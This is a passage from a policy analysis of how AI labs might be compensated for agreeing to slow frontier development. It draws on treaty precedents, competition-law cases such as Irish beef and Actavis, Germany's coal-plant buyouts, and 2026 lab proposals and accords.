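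Ukraine had already let Russia remove about 2,500 shorter-range weapons by mid-1992, before anyone had settled these questions, and it used the strategic warheads as leverage to settle them. In September 1993 its president, Leonid Kravchuk, seemed to have reached a deal with Russia, but it collapsed almost immediately. Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament* reported that US officials admitted Kravchuk had twice agreed to similar measures and then reneged. The United States then joined the talks directly.

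The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. Its annex set out a first exchange. Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle the warheads. Both sides would deliver the rest over the same period, so neither had to deliver everything first.

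Part of the payment came from the uranium in the weapons. Highly enriched uranium from a warhead can be diluted to make fuel for power stations, and Russia had a contract to sell such uranium to the United States. Russia was short of cash, so the United States advanced it $60 million to help move the warheads and make the fuel, and planned to deduct this from its later payments for the uranium. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million to help it destroy missiles and silos.

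The parties kept their commitments. A White House fact sheet of June 1996, reproduced with the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), reported that all the warheads had left Ukraine and that the fuel was arriving on schedule. American aid commitments had by then reached almost $400 million, more than twice the promised minimum.

Pifer attributes the success to terms that met the minimum requirements of all three countries, which is the participation condition. He also thinks the American preoccupation with the weapons may have raised their price by convincing some Ukrainians that the weapons were a valuable bargaining chip. Labs that publicly describe one rival's participation as essential similarly risk raising the payment that rival demands.

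Other parties can also receive what a holdout wins. Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to give up their Soviet weapons with much less resistance, and the statement promised them compensation for their uranium too.

### Payment for lost security

Money could compensate Ukraine for the uranium and the scrapped silos, but not for the protection that the nuclear weapons might have given it. For that loss, Ukraine received the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), signed in Budapest that December. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it and not to coerce it economically. They also promised to seek action by the United Nations Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. The parties agreed to consult if a question arose about any of these promises.

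None of the states that gave Ukraine security assurances in return for its nuclear warheads promised to defend it. Russia, the country Ukraine had most reason to fear, could also veto any Security Council action. Once Ukraine had given up its last warhead, it had nothing left to withhold from a party that broke its word.

Problems with the assurances began before 2014. In 2013, Russia imposed trade sanctions to dissuade Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. These sanctions look very much like the economic coercion Russia had renounced. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* notes that Ukraine did not invoke the memorandum then or during its 2003 dispute with Russia over Tuzla Island. Perhaps its leaders doubted that consultation would achieve anything.

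Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and annexed it in March. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, but Russia did not attend. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions, but the memorandum did not oblige them to do more. Ukraine registered the document with the United Nations that October. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country.

Ukraine may have been right to take the deal to give up its nuclear weapons, even though it received much less than it was promised. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to turn the warheads into a usable deterrent. It would also have faced isolation while its economy was shrinking fast. By the end of the 1990s, it was among the world's largest recipients of American aid, and its relations with Europe had improved, which would have been very difficult if it had kept the weapons.

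The agreement worked completely for the governments that wanted the nuclear weapons out of Ukraine. This should worry a leading lab that is asked to give up its lead in return for a promise that its rivals will not exploit their new position, because the rivals would get what they wanted whether or not they kept the promise.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Fur seals | Ozone layer | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
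| Who stood to lose | Canada and Japan | Developing countries | Ukraine |
| Who paid | Owners of the breeding islands | Industrial countries | Russia and the United States |
| Form of payment | Skins and cash advances | Grants and later deadlines | Reactor fuel, aid and assurances |
| Basis for the amount | A share of the harvest | Cost of conversion or closure | Uranium content and dismantling costs; no measure for security |
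| What held the payer to its word | Annual deliveries and minimum harvests | Recipients could delay their phase-out | Warheads exchanged for fuel in stages; little behind the assurances |
| What held the recipient to its word | Ship seizures and an import ban | Instalments and trade restrictions | Fuel and aid that arrived as it disarmed |
| Result | The herd recovered; Japan left after 29 years | Almost complete phase-out | Disarmament succeeded; the assurances failed |

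Payment worked best where both sides could measure what they exchanged, the gain could fund the payment, and staying out put a party at a disadvantage, though no case fits this description perfectly. The countries in the fur seal treaty never measured the sealers' loss, and did not need to, because they agreed on shares of something they could count. The health benefits of protecting the ozone layer could not be transferred, but the payments worked because the countries that benefited had tax revenue. Counting the payment seems to matter more than calculating the loss exactly.

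The strongest evidence comes from comparisons within a single case, though even these are imperfect. The governments that promised Ukraine fuel and aid delivered them, but one of those governments, Russia, broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia had to supply the fuel for only a few years but respect the borders forever, and many governments would keep a promise for a few years but not for decades. The failed fur seal convention of 1897 and the successful one of 1911 involved the same four countries, but the herd had shrunk in between, which gave all of them more reason to settle.

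Three cases cannot show which conditions were necessary. Each treaty combined payments with other pressures, and chemical companies' progress with substitutes made the Montreal Protocol cheaper than many had feared. These cases are famous partly because the parties reached agreement. A fair test would include treaties that failed because nobody could agree on a price, but these leave fewer records.

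The parties were also governments, which can tax, patrol the sea and close a market, while a group of labs cannot. The labs can offer cash and computing power, which resemble the skins and fuel paid under the treaties, but a leading lab's loss of competitive position is closer to Ukraine's loss of security.

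## Paying companies to give up market position: competition law and state buyouts

No competition law stops one government from paying another to give up hunting seals or making CFCs, but a company that pays a rival to produce less is usually breaking the law, because many cartels work this way. In 2010, for example, the Dutch competition authority found that 15 flour producers had run a cartel (ACM, *Fine cartels flour producers*). They had bought one competitor and taken it off the market, and had compensated another for lost revenue on condition that it did not disrupt the cartel.

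Payments like these can satisfy every company's participation condition. The trouble is that the surplus counts only the companies' gains and losses, while their customers pay higher prices or get a worse product. The surplus of $23 billion in the four-lab example also leaves customers out, although they would wait longer for better models. (It leaves out the public's benefit from a lower risk of disaster too, which may be far larger.)

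The four labs differ from a cartel in one respect, which is that their businesses would lose a combined $25 billion under the agreement, whereas a cartel raises its members' combined profits. The labs would therefore sign only because they value safety, but a court could not observe how much they value it. Real labs might also save billions on training and charge more for their existing models, in which case a slowdown could raise their combined profits.

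### The Irish beef case

In 1998 a study for the Irish government and the beef industry recommended cutting the number of beef processors in Ireland from 20 to between four and six, with the companies that stayed compensating those that left. A government task force reached similar conclusions a year later. In 2002 the ten main processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out the plan. The plan led to the European Court of Justice's 2008 judgment in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd*.

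The plan would have removed about 25% of the industry's capacity, equivalent to 420,000 cattle a year. Each departing company would negotiate its compensation with the remaining ones. The society would pay the compensation in stages with money borrowed from the remaining companies, and would repay them from a levy on the cattle they processed. The levy would be €2 for each animal up to a company's traditional volume and €11 for each animal above it. A company with a traditional volume of 100,000 cattle a year would pay €200,000 for processing that many, and another €220,000 if it took on 20,000 more from a departed rival.

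In return, the departing companies would put their plants out of use, or sell the equipment abroad or to the remaining companies for spare parts. They could not use the land for beef processing for five years or compete in Irish beef processing for two.

The Irish competition authority went to court in 2003 and lost in the High Court. The Supreme Court then asked the European court whether the plan restricted competition "by object", meaning it was so harmful by nature that nobody had to prove its actual effects. BIDS argued that the remaining companies could easily meet demand and stayed free to set their own prices and volumes, and that up to 90% of demand came from outside Ireland.

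The court ruled against BIDS. European law requires each company to decide for itself how to act on the market. Without the plan, the processors could have raised their profits only by competing harder or merging. The plan let them avoid both and share the cost. The €11 levy discouraged the remaining companies from growing. The restrictions on plants kept out newcomers, because building a plant costs much more than taking one over.

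The court held that the companies' good intentions were irrelevant to whether they had restricted competition, and that the time limits on the restrictions did not change their nature. Labs that agreed to pause for 18 months to prevent a disaster would have to answer both points. The Irish government's encouragement of the plan did not make it lawful either.

The plan's good intentions could still have helped it qualify for an exemption. European law exempts a restrictive agreement if it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The case went back to the Irish High Court to decide whether the plan met these conditions. The European Commission intervened in 2010, and BIDS withdrew its claim in January 2011 before the court could rule, according to *Agreements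 to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*, a page by the Irish regulator CCPC.

### Closures that a regulator allowed

BIDS had cited a case with the opposite outcome, in which the European Commission exempted an agreement among Dutch brick manufacturers in April 1994. The manufacturers were making more bricks than they could sell, and they planned to close outdated plants together and share the cost. The Commission accepted that production would become cheaper once it moved to more modern plants, and that coordinating the closures would make it easier to look after workers who lost their jobs.

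The two cases are compatible. The brick agreement also restricted competition, but the Commission found that it met the conditions for an exemption. The beef processors gave up before it was decided whether their agreement met those conditions.

The bricks exemption may not have worked as intended. In the parliamentary question *Anticompetitive forming of a cartel within the Netherlands brick industry*, Konrad (2002) complained that the exemption covered only common bricks, while the Dutch industry made mostly the more expensive facing bricks and applied the exemption to those. He also alleged dramatic price increases in a market that a few companies had come to dominate. These are a politician's allegations, not findings, but a similar risk exists for AI, because labs with permission to slow one kind of training could stretch it to cover ordinary product development.

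The European Commission allowed a similar arrangement in steel when its *Commission Decision of 21 December 1993* (1994) authorized joint financing of plant closures under the separate treaty for coal and steel. It later became stricter. In a memo welcoming the beef ruling, the European Commission (2008) called agreements between competitors to restrict capacity "hardcore" restrictions. When companies asked for similar plans after the 2008 financial crisis, the Commission started from the premise that they may not jointly remove excess capacity in a downturn, according to Oxera's *Competition law enforcement* (2018).

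A Dutch case from 2013 is closer to AI safety, because the benefit was to the public rather than the industry. Power companies planned to close five old coal plants together as part of a national energy agreement. Lexgo's *Dutch competition authority concludes that elements in the Dutch energy agreement violate* reports that the competition authority calculated this would remove about 10% of Dutch generating capacity and raise prices. The authority put the cost to electricity buyers at about €75 million a year and the benefit of cleaner air at about €30 million, so it objected. It gave no credit for lower carbon dioxide emissions, because other European companies could use the emission permits that the closed plants no longer needed. A regulator could discount the benefits of a pacing agreement in the same way if labs outside it would build whatever its members held back.

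The Dutch government then set minimum efficiency standards that the old plants could not meet, and all five had closed by 2017. Competitors could not lawfully agree among themselves to close the plants, but they could close them in response to regulation.

### Paying a rival to delay a product

The leading American case on such payments concerns AndroGel, a testosterone drug. Solvay obtained a patent on it in 2003. Actavis and Paddock soon applied to sell generic versions, and Solvay sued them, according to UNCTAD's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis Inc* (2020). In a 2006 settlement, Actavis agreed not to sell its generic until August 2015, about five and a half years before the patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to doctors. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years.

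A drug maker that sues a generic company for patent infringement can gain by paying that company to stay off the market. Suppose a drug earns its maker $100 million a year without competition. If a generic enters, the maker earns $40 million and the generic company earns $15 million. The maker could pay its rival $30 million to stay out and keep $70 million, which leaves both better off. Patients and insurers fund the payment by continuing to pay the higher price.

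The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, sued. A lower court had held that such a settlement is lawful as long as it keeps competitors out no more than the patent itself could. The FTC wanted courts to presume that the payments are illegal. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected both positions and told courts to apply the "rule of reason", under which they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

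The Court treated the size of the payment as evidence. A payment may be legitimate if it is no larger than the legal costs it saves, or if it buys services at a fair price. A large payment without such an explanation suggests that the company fears competition and is sharing its profits to prevent it. Cozen O'Connor's *Supreme Court*, a law firm's summary, quotes the Court's concern that the payment removes "the most motivated challenger". In a pacing agreement, that description would fit the lab closest to releasing a more capable model.

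The Supreme Court applied this relatively lenient test in *Actavis* because Solvay had a patent, which might have entitled it to exclude the generic anyway. Labs usually have no such right to keep a rival's model off the market, so *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990) is probably the better guide. In that case, two companies that taught bar exam courses competed in Georgia until one withdrew and the other agreed to pay it $100 per student and 40% of any revenue above $350 per student. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court held the agreement illegal without requiring further analysis of the market.

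### Pacing agreements under American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without hearing any justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason.

In a joint pause, rival labs would promise each other to hold back their models. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might see this as restricting output and condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence could fail. In 1978 a society of engineers argued to the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead allows that judges might treat AI differently because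 the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the agreement.

The labs have better arguments than the engineers. They could say that joint testing helps competition by giving customers a more reliable product, rather than objecting to competition itself. Courts have also applied the rule of reason to arrangements they have little experience with, and to industries where the product can't exist without some restraint, such as sports leagues, which have to agree on the rules of the game. A lab could argue that customers will not be able to buy advanced AI for long if it causes a disaster, though that stretches the precedent a good deal.

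The risk depends on the design. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead's longer paper, examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs pause work on a type of model if one model of that type fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead's analysis does not cover payments, so the last column of the table is an inference from the cases above.

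| Version | What the labs promise | Antitrust risk without payment | Likely effect of a payment between labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing | Little, since there is no agreement | Creates the missing agreement |
| Pausing agreement | To pause under a contract with one another | Considerable | Adds evidence and a possible second violation |
| Mutual auditor | To pause when a shared auditor tells them to | Uncertain, but easier to defend | Makes the separate contracts look like one |
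| Legal requirement | To obey the law | None | Safe only if the law provides for it |

If the labs lost in court, customers could recover three times their losses, and American law makes each participant liable for the whole amount. Suppose the pause in the four-lab example costs customers $10 billion and the labs see a one-in-five chance of having to pay $30 billion. The expected cost is $6 billion, which reduces the surplus from $23 billion to $17 billion. The plaintiffs could also collect the full $30 billion from A, which received only $18 billion for pausing, so A would want the other labs to promise in advance to share any judgment.

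The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs may recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. But Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. Labs could probably use the Act to test one another's models or share computing power for safety research, but not to slow down together.

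### Does a payment make the agreement harder to defend?

No court has ruled on a pacing agreement, with or without a payment, so any claim about how competition law would treat one is an inference. A payment probably makes the agreement harder to defend, mainly because it suggests a commercial motive.

In the Irish case, BIDS described the €11 levy as the price the remaining companies paid to acquire the departing companies' customers. Labs B and C gain $15 billion in business from the ceiling, largely from customers who would otherwise have bought from A. If they pay A $18 billion, a plaintiff can argue that they have bought A's customers. The labs would reply that paying $3 billion more than the business is worth shows they also care about safety. That is a decent argument, but they would have to prove both the $18 billion and the $15 billion, and the $15 billion is only a forecast.

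The payment would also weaken any claim that each lab had slowed down on its own, because a bank transfer between competitors is hard to explain without an agreement. The terms that make a side payment effective, such as stopping the instalments whenever A trained a larger model, would also be the most useful evidence for a plaintiff, because they would show exactly what B and C were paying for.

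However, the payment might not weaken the labs' legal defense. If a court would condemn the agreement per se even without a payment, adding one cannot make it more illegal. Under the rule of reason, the payment might help show that A suffered a real loss, which a member of a successful cartel would not. This could persuade a judge who already believed in the danger, but it would do little to help the labs that paid and gained market share.

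Labs could lower the risk by paying only for services that have a market value of their own. B and C might hire A to test their models, or cover the wages of A's safety researchers. A court following Actavis would ask whether the services were worth the money. If B and C paid $18 billion for testing worth $1 billion, they would have to justify the other $17 billion, so this method can pay for A's work as an evaluator but can't compensate A for losing its lead.

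Paying A in shares of B and C would not avoid the problem. American merger law exempts small shareholdings bought purely as an investment, but these labs would exchange shares partly to compete less.

### Waiver, guidance or neither

AI companies have sought guidance on competition law since at least 2024, when Anthropic told a federal agency that regulators should clarify what safety coordination is permissible. That December the Justice Department and the FTC instead withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they considered outdated. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. In the first half of 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several commenters asked them to protect safety collaboration among AI labs.

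Amodei went further in September, suggesting coordination "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight. An inquiry, unlike a waiver, protects nobody from a lawsuit. The agencies could not grant a full waiver by themselves. They can promise not to sue, for example in a business review letter, where the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

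Congress has already created one antitrust exemption that the president can use. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement get a defence against antitrust claims, and the government used this in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But the law is mainly meant to increase production of what the country needs in an emergency, so a plan to produce less would fit it awkwardly.

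Most antitrust specialists seem to oppose a new exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked a group of experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. The most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance. Some thought existing law was enough and that a standard-setting body could handle safety. At least one wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. Another doubted, given the engineers' case, that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all, and so preferred guidance to relying on existing law.

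*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". There are grounds for suspicion, since a shared limit on the pace of AI development keeps the leaders ahead, and an exemption would let them enforce it against one another without legal risk. Companies have also used public-spirited aims as cover before. ACM's *The assessment of anticompetitive practices as a result of sustainability initiatives* mentions detergent makers that the European Commission fined €315.2 million for operating a cartel under the pretence of an environmental standard.

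Guidance may be enough for shared testing and incident reports, which most specialists already consider defensible. A side payment of $18 billion would require a statute, because no general counsel would risk treble damages by relying on guidance that binds only two agencies. Felstead proposes amending the research Act to allow output restrictions that reduce a demonstrated risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and review. If Congress wanted to cover payments too, it should at least forbid paying new companies to stay out of the market and require a public body to approve the amount of any payment. Otherwise the leading labs could use the exemption to buy off future competitors.

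### What directors may approve

The boards of the companies involved must also approve a payment. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must act with care and in the interest of the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it.

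This should protect many boards that decide to pay a rival. The directors of B and C have to explain paying $3 billion more than their companies gain in business, and they can say that a disaster would destroy those companies along with everyone else. Their case would be weaker if they said they were paying purely for the good of humanity. In a 2010 case about Craigslist, a Delaware court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not pursue a social mission while openly disregarding shareholder value.

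Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. This gives them more freedom than the directors of an ordinary company like Alphabet, Google's parent, to pay for safety or to accept less than full compensation for losing a lead. Shareholders can still sue, but courts will usually uphold a balanced decision by informed and independent directors.

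None of this protects directors who knowingly break the law, even if the plan is profitable or well-meant. If the company's lawyers advise that a payment is probably illegal, directors who approve it anyway may be personally liable, so a board would want the antitrust question settled before approving a payment. It would also want a record of how it valued the safety gain, which would be difficult to write if the labs disagreed about the danger.

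### When the state pays

A government can avoid most of these problems by paying the lab itself. The Sherman Act does not apply to the federal government, and if each lab signed its own contract with the government, the labs would not have to promise one another anything. Germany has used this approach with coal, paying plant operators to close their plants.

A 2020 law requires Germany to stop burning coal for power by 2038 at the latest. The government negotiated a deal to pay €4.35 billion to the two main operators of plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. RWE would get €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. In return, the companies accepted closure dates and gave up their right to sue.

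The money was for lost profits and the extra cost of restoring the mines earlier than planned. To estimate lost profits, Germany compared what the plants would earn with and without the phase-out and converted the difference to a present value. The result depends heavily on forecasts. For example, a hypothetical plant generates 5 million megawatt-hours a year and sells each for €50. Each megawatt-hour costs €20 in fuel and operation and emits a tonne of carbon dioxide, for which the plant must buy a permit. If permits cost €25, the plant earns €25 million a year, and closing it five years early costs the owner up to €125 million. If permits cost €30, the plant makes no profit, and closing it costs the owner nothing.

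Permits cost about €25 in 2020 and more than €80 by early 2022. That should have made lignite much less profitable, but then Russia cut its gas deliveries and electricity prices soared. Each of these changes would have made a 2020 estimate of the lost profits wrong within two years.

European governments may not subsidize companies in ways that distort competition unless the Commission approves. In March 2021 the Commission opened an investigation into the lignite payments. It doubted that Germany needed to compensate for lost profits so far in the future, questioned the assumed prices of fuel and carbon permits, and said it had received no figures for individual plants. It also wanted better evidence on the cost of restoring the mines.

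RWE agreed in 2022 to stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years earlier than planned, for the same €2.6 billion. It also got permission to run two units longer during the energy crisis. The Commission approved the payment in December 2023, after Germany revised its calculations. RWE agreed to give up eight more years without more money, which suggests that it no longer expected to earn much in the 2030s, and perhaps that the original sum was generous.

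About €1.2 billion of LEAG's payment covers restoring the mines and helping workers. LEAG gets the other €550 million or so, for lost profits, only if its plants would still have been profitable when they closed. The Commission later approved this arrangement too.

Germany used auctions to set closure payments for most hard coal plants. Operators named the price at which they would close, and the government accepted the cheapest bids, adjusted for the emissions each closure would save. The first auction, in 2020, removed about 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million, an average of roughly €66,000 per megawatt against a ceiling of €165,000. The ceiling fell in later rounds, and operators that waited too long would have to close their plants without compensation. Competition between bidders and the risk of getting nothing discouraged operators from exaggerating their losses.

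An auction would work badly for frontier labs. Germany could accept bids from almost any plant, because one plant's megawatts are much like another's. A pacing agreement has to include the leader, and a government that paid the three cheapest labs to slow down would leave the most dangerous one free to continue. The government would have to negotiate with A directly, as Germany did with RWE.

The LEAG formula is more promising. A government could immediately pay A for costs it can check, such as idle computing power and researchers on leave, and make the rest of the payment depend on what happens later. The later payment would be harder to calculate than LEAG's, because electricity has a market price whether or not a particular plant is running, while nobody can observe what customers would have paid for a model that A never released. The government could use sales of comparable models from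 B and C as a rough guide. If those models sold poorly, A's lead was probably worth less than A claimed.

A state buyout also needs a legislature willing to pay, and voters may ask why their taxes should go to one of the richest companies in the world. The German government could tell voters when each coal plant would close. A government that bought out A could point only to a model that did not appear and a disaster that might never have happened anyway. It could save money by ordering A to slow down without compensating it, as the Dutch government did with its old coal plants when it raised the efficiency standard. But A would then have a strong reason to fight the law in court and in the legislature, and a payment might be worth the expense if it brought the limits into force a year sooner.

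## What AI companies have proposed and signed

As of early December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have offered to pay a rival for lost competitive position or asked for such a payment itself. The companies have promised to bear their own costs or asked for rules that bind every lab equally. Equal rules keep a careful lab from losing business to a careless one, but don't help a lab that would lose position even if every other lab obeyed.

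### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In 2018, when it was still a nonprofit, OpenAI made the commitment that comes closest to addressing a lab that loses competitive position. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it was concerned the last stage of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would leave no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

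Under this promise in its charter, OpenAI would help a lab that had moved ahead of it. The leading lab would gain staff and computing power, and it could take more care because it would have one fewer competitor. Only OpenAI would give anything up. A nonprofit could promise that because it had no shareholders, but OpenAI's present investors would lose much of their money unless they received a share in the leading project. The charter mentions no such share, though a case-by-case agreement could have included one.

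OpenAI would also have decided which rivals were safety-conscious enough to help. OpenAI did not mention the promise in its November 2026 statement. It called for common safety standards and for competition in which many companies can succeed, which suggests that it no longer plans around a single project that everyone else would join.

### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge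 of the results.

CNA (2026) reported that on 3 December officials and the companies set dates for these steps. The companies are to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to adopt minimum standards for their controls and aim to have the board committee meet.

Under the accord, each company pays for its own controls, which cost little for companies of this size, and none has to slow down. Every signer could therefore be no worse off by signing, even without a payment, so the accord is poor evidence that labs would accept a real loss of position for free. An audit might reveal a problem that delays a release, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company that fears delay can therefore look for a lenient auditor.

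Companies are more likely to refuse later. The signers agreed to meet to establish common standards, and the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says that governments might eventually turn the steps into law. If those standards came to include a limit on capabilities, the leading company and those behind it would disagree about its form.

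Meta has supported the accord, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the labs' technology. He also stressed the need for public confidence at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has since warned against handing society over to AI. These remarks support checks and caution, but none of them commits Meta to a slower pace or concerns compensation. If Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, as Alberto thinks, Meta has a commercial reason to prefer audits to a common speed limit, which would make it harder for Meta to catch up.

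### Anthropic's proposals and its own delay

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab admit outside evaluators, that labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Even this step could expose a lab's intellectual property. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that this is why the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

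Amodei thought some forms of coordination among labs would need government support. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China throughout. A Chinese lab that joined would therefore have to slow down and remain short of chips, and would be offered nothing in return.

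Amodei offers labs reputation as an incentive. His November essay describes a "race to the top", in which a lab with good safety practices attracts better staff and its rivals then copy it. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose it. He says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. He may well be right, but a hiring advantage, like an advantage in customers' trust, disappears once every lab has to follow the same practice, so it cannot compensate a leading lab for accepting a limit that applies to all of them.

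Anthropic's training delay is the clearest case of a lab accepting a loss. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if safety had not improved enough by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considers six weeks substantial because the gap between American labs is seldom longer than a few months and Chinese labs usually trail them by no more than a year. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's closest rival, if it had one.

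The real loss is probably smaller than that. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay. The company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees, which will slow it down for as long as they stay in those roles. Rivals benefit from both the delay and the staff moves without paying anything.

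Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise gives no reason to think that investors punished the delay, but it isn't good evidence that they rewarded it, and it doesn't measure what the delay was worth. Tech Trenches notes that a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, so investors learned little about the cost from the announcement.

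According to the same post, Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. That pledge worked like a minimum-participation clause. It protected Anthropic's position, but a single rival's refusal would have cancelled it. Rivals can't block the November delay, but they can benefit from it without doing anything themselves.

Amodei does not expect voluntary action to be enough, and he wants Congress to pass a law. Besides evaluators, the law would require risk assessments, outside testing, limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing of the most capable models. According to UA.News, the law could do the pacing by capping the computing power that labs use to improve capabilities, or by blocking models above a certain capability level until they have adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option, with a regulator choosing the levels.

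This preference bears on the suspicion that he wants to protect Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Yet Amodei has chosen the option that is riskier for a leader, because a block at a given level would stop every lab at the same point and let followers catch up, while a cap on computing power would mainly slow every lab down. The block is less risky for a leader that expects to have the best safeguards, since it could pass each level quickly while a follower with weaker safeguards stayed below. Such followers and open-weight developers would have the most reason to oppose the law.

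Congress could compensate such labs without spending money by overriding state AI laws, so that they had one set of rules to follow, or by protecting them from lawsuits if they complied. Amodei opposes both. In passages that thezvi quotes, he argues that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. Thezvi agrees with him. They may be right, since the threat of a lawsuit gives a lab a reason to be careful. But the bill would then have to pass without the two cheapest side payments available to Congress. Anthropic may have been more flexible in private. A draft bill that it had promoted leaked in October, and one of its lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones.

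### OpenAI's proposal for shared standards

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their statement a few hours after Amodei's. They gave OpenAI's September pause as an example of what happens without shared standards. OpenAI slowed down without knowing whether other labs were being as careful, and this hurt its competitive position. Altman and Brockman do not ask for reimbursement, but they want every lab to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, so that a careful lab will not fall behind next time.

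The first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. It would therefore mainly burden labs whose models are hard to monitor, for example because they do much of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Such a lab might have to abandon a method that made it competitive. It could be the leader or a follower, so knowing how the labs rank is not enough to predict which ones would lose.

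A lab that expected to lose competitive position could refuse. The statement does not explain who would verify compliance or what would happen to a lab that did not comply, and it gives governments no specific role, as Diario TI notes. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI has agreed to publish its results on perplexity, the measure it favours for the thresholds, even though it considers those results commercially sensitive.

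OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. Taken literally, this would require a lab to accept an enormous loss without compensation. But each lab would judge for itself whether its way of building superintelligence gave up human control, just as OpenAI would have judged its rivals under the 2018 charter.

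### Moving computing power to customers

Some researchers outside the labs have designed agreements that would reduce the labs' losses instead of compensating the labs for them. The most detailed recent plan is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the research group whose forecasting model Gould and Bostock used. Under the plan, labs would shift computing power from improving capabilities to serving customers and making AI safer.

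| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
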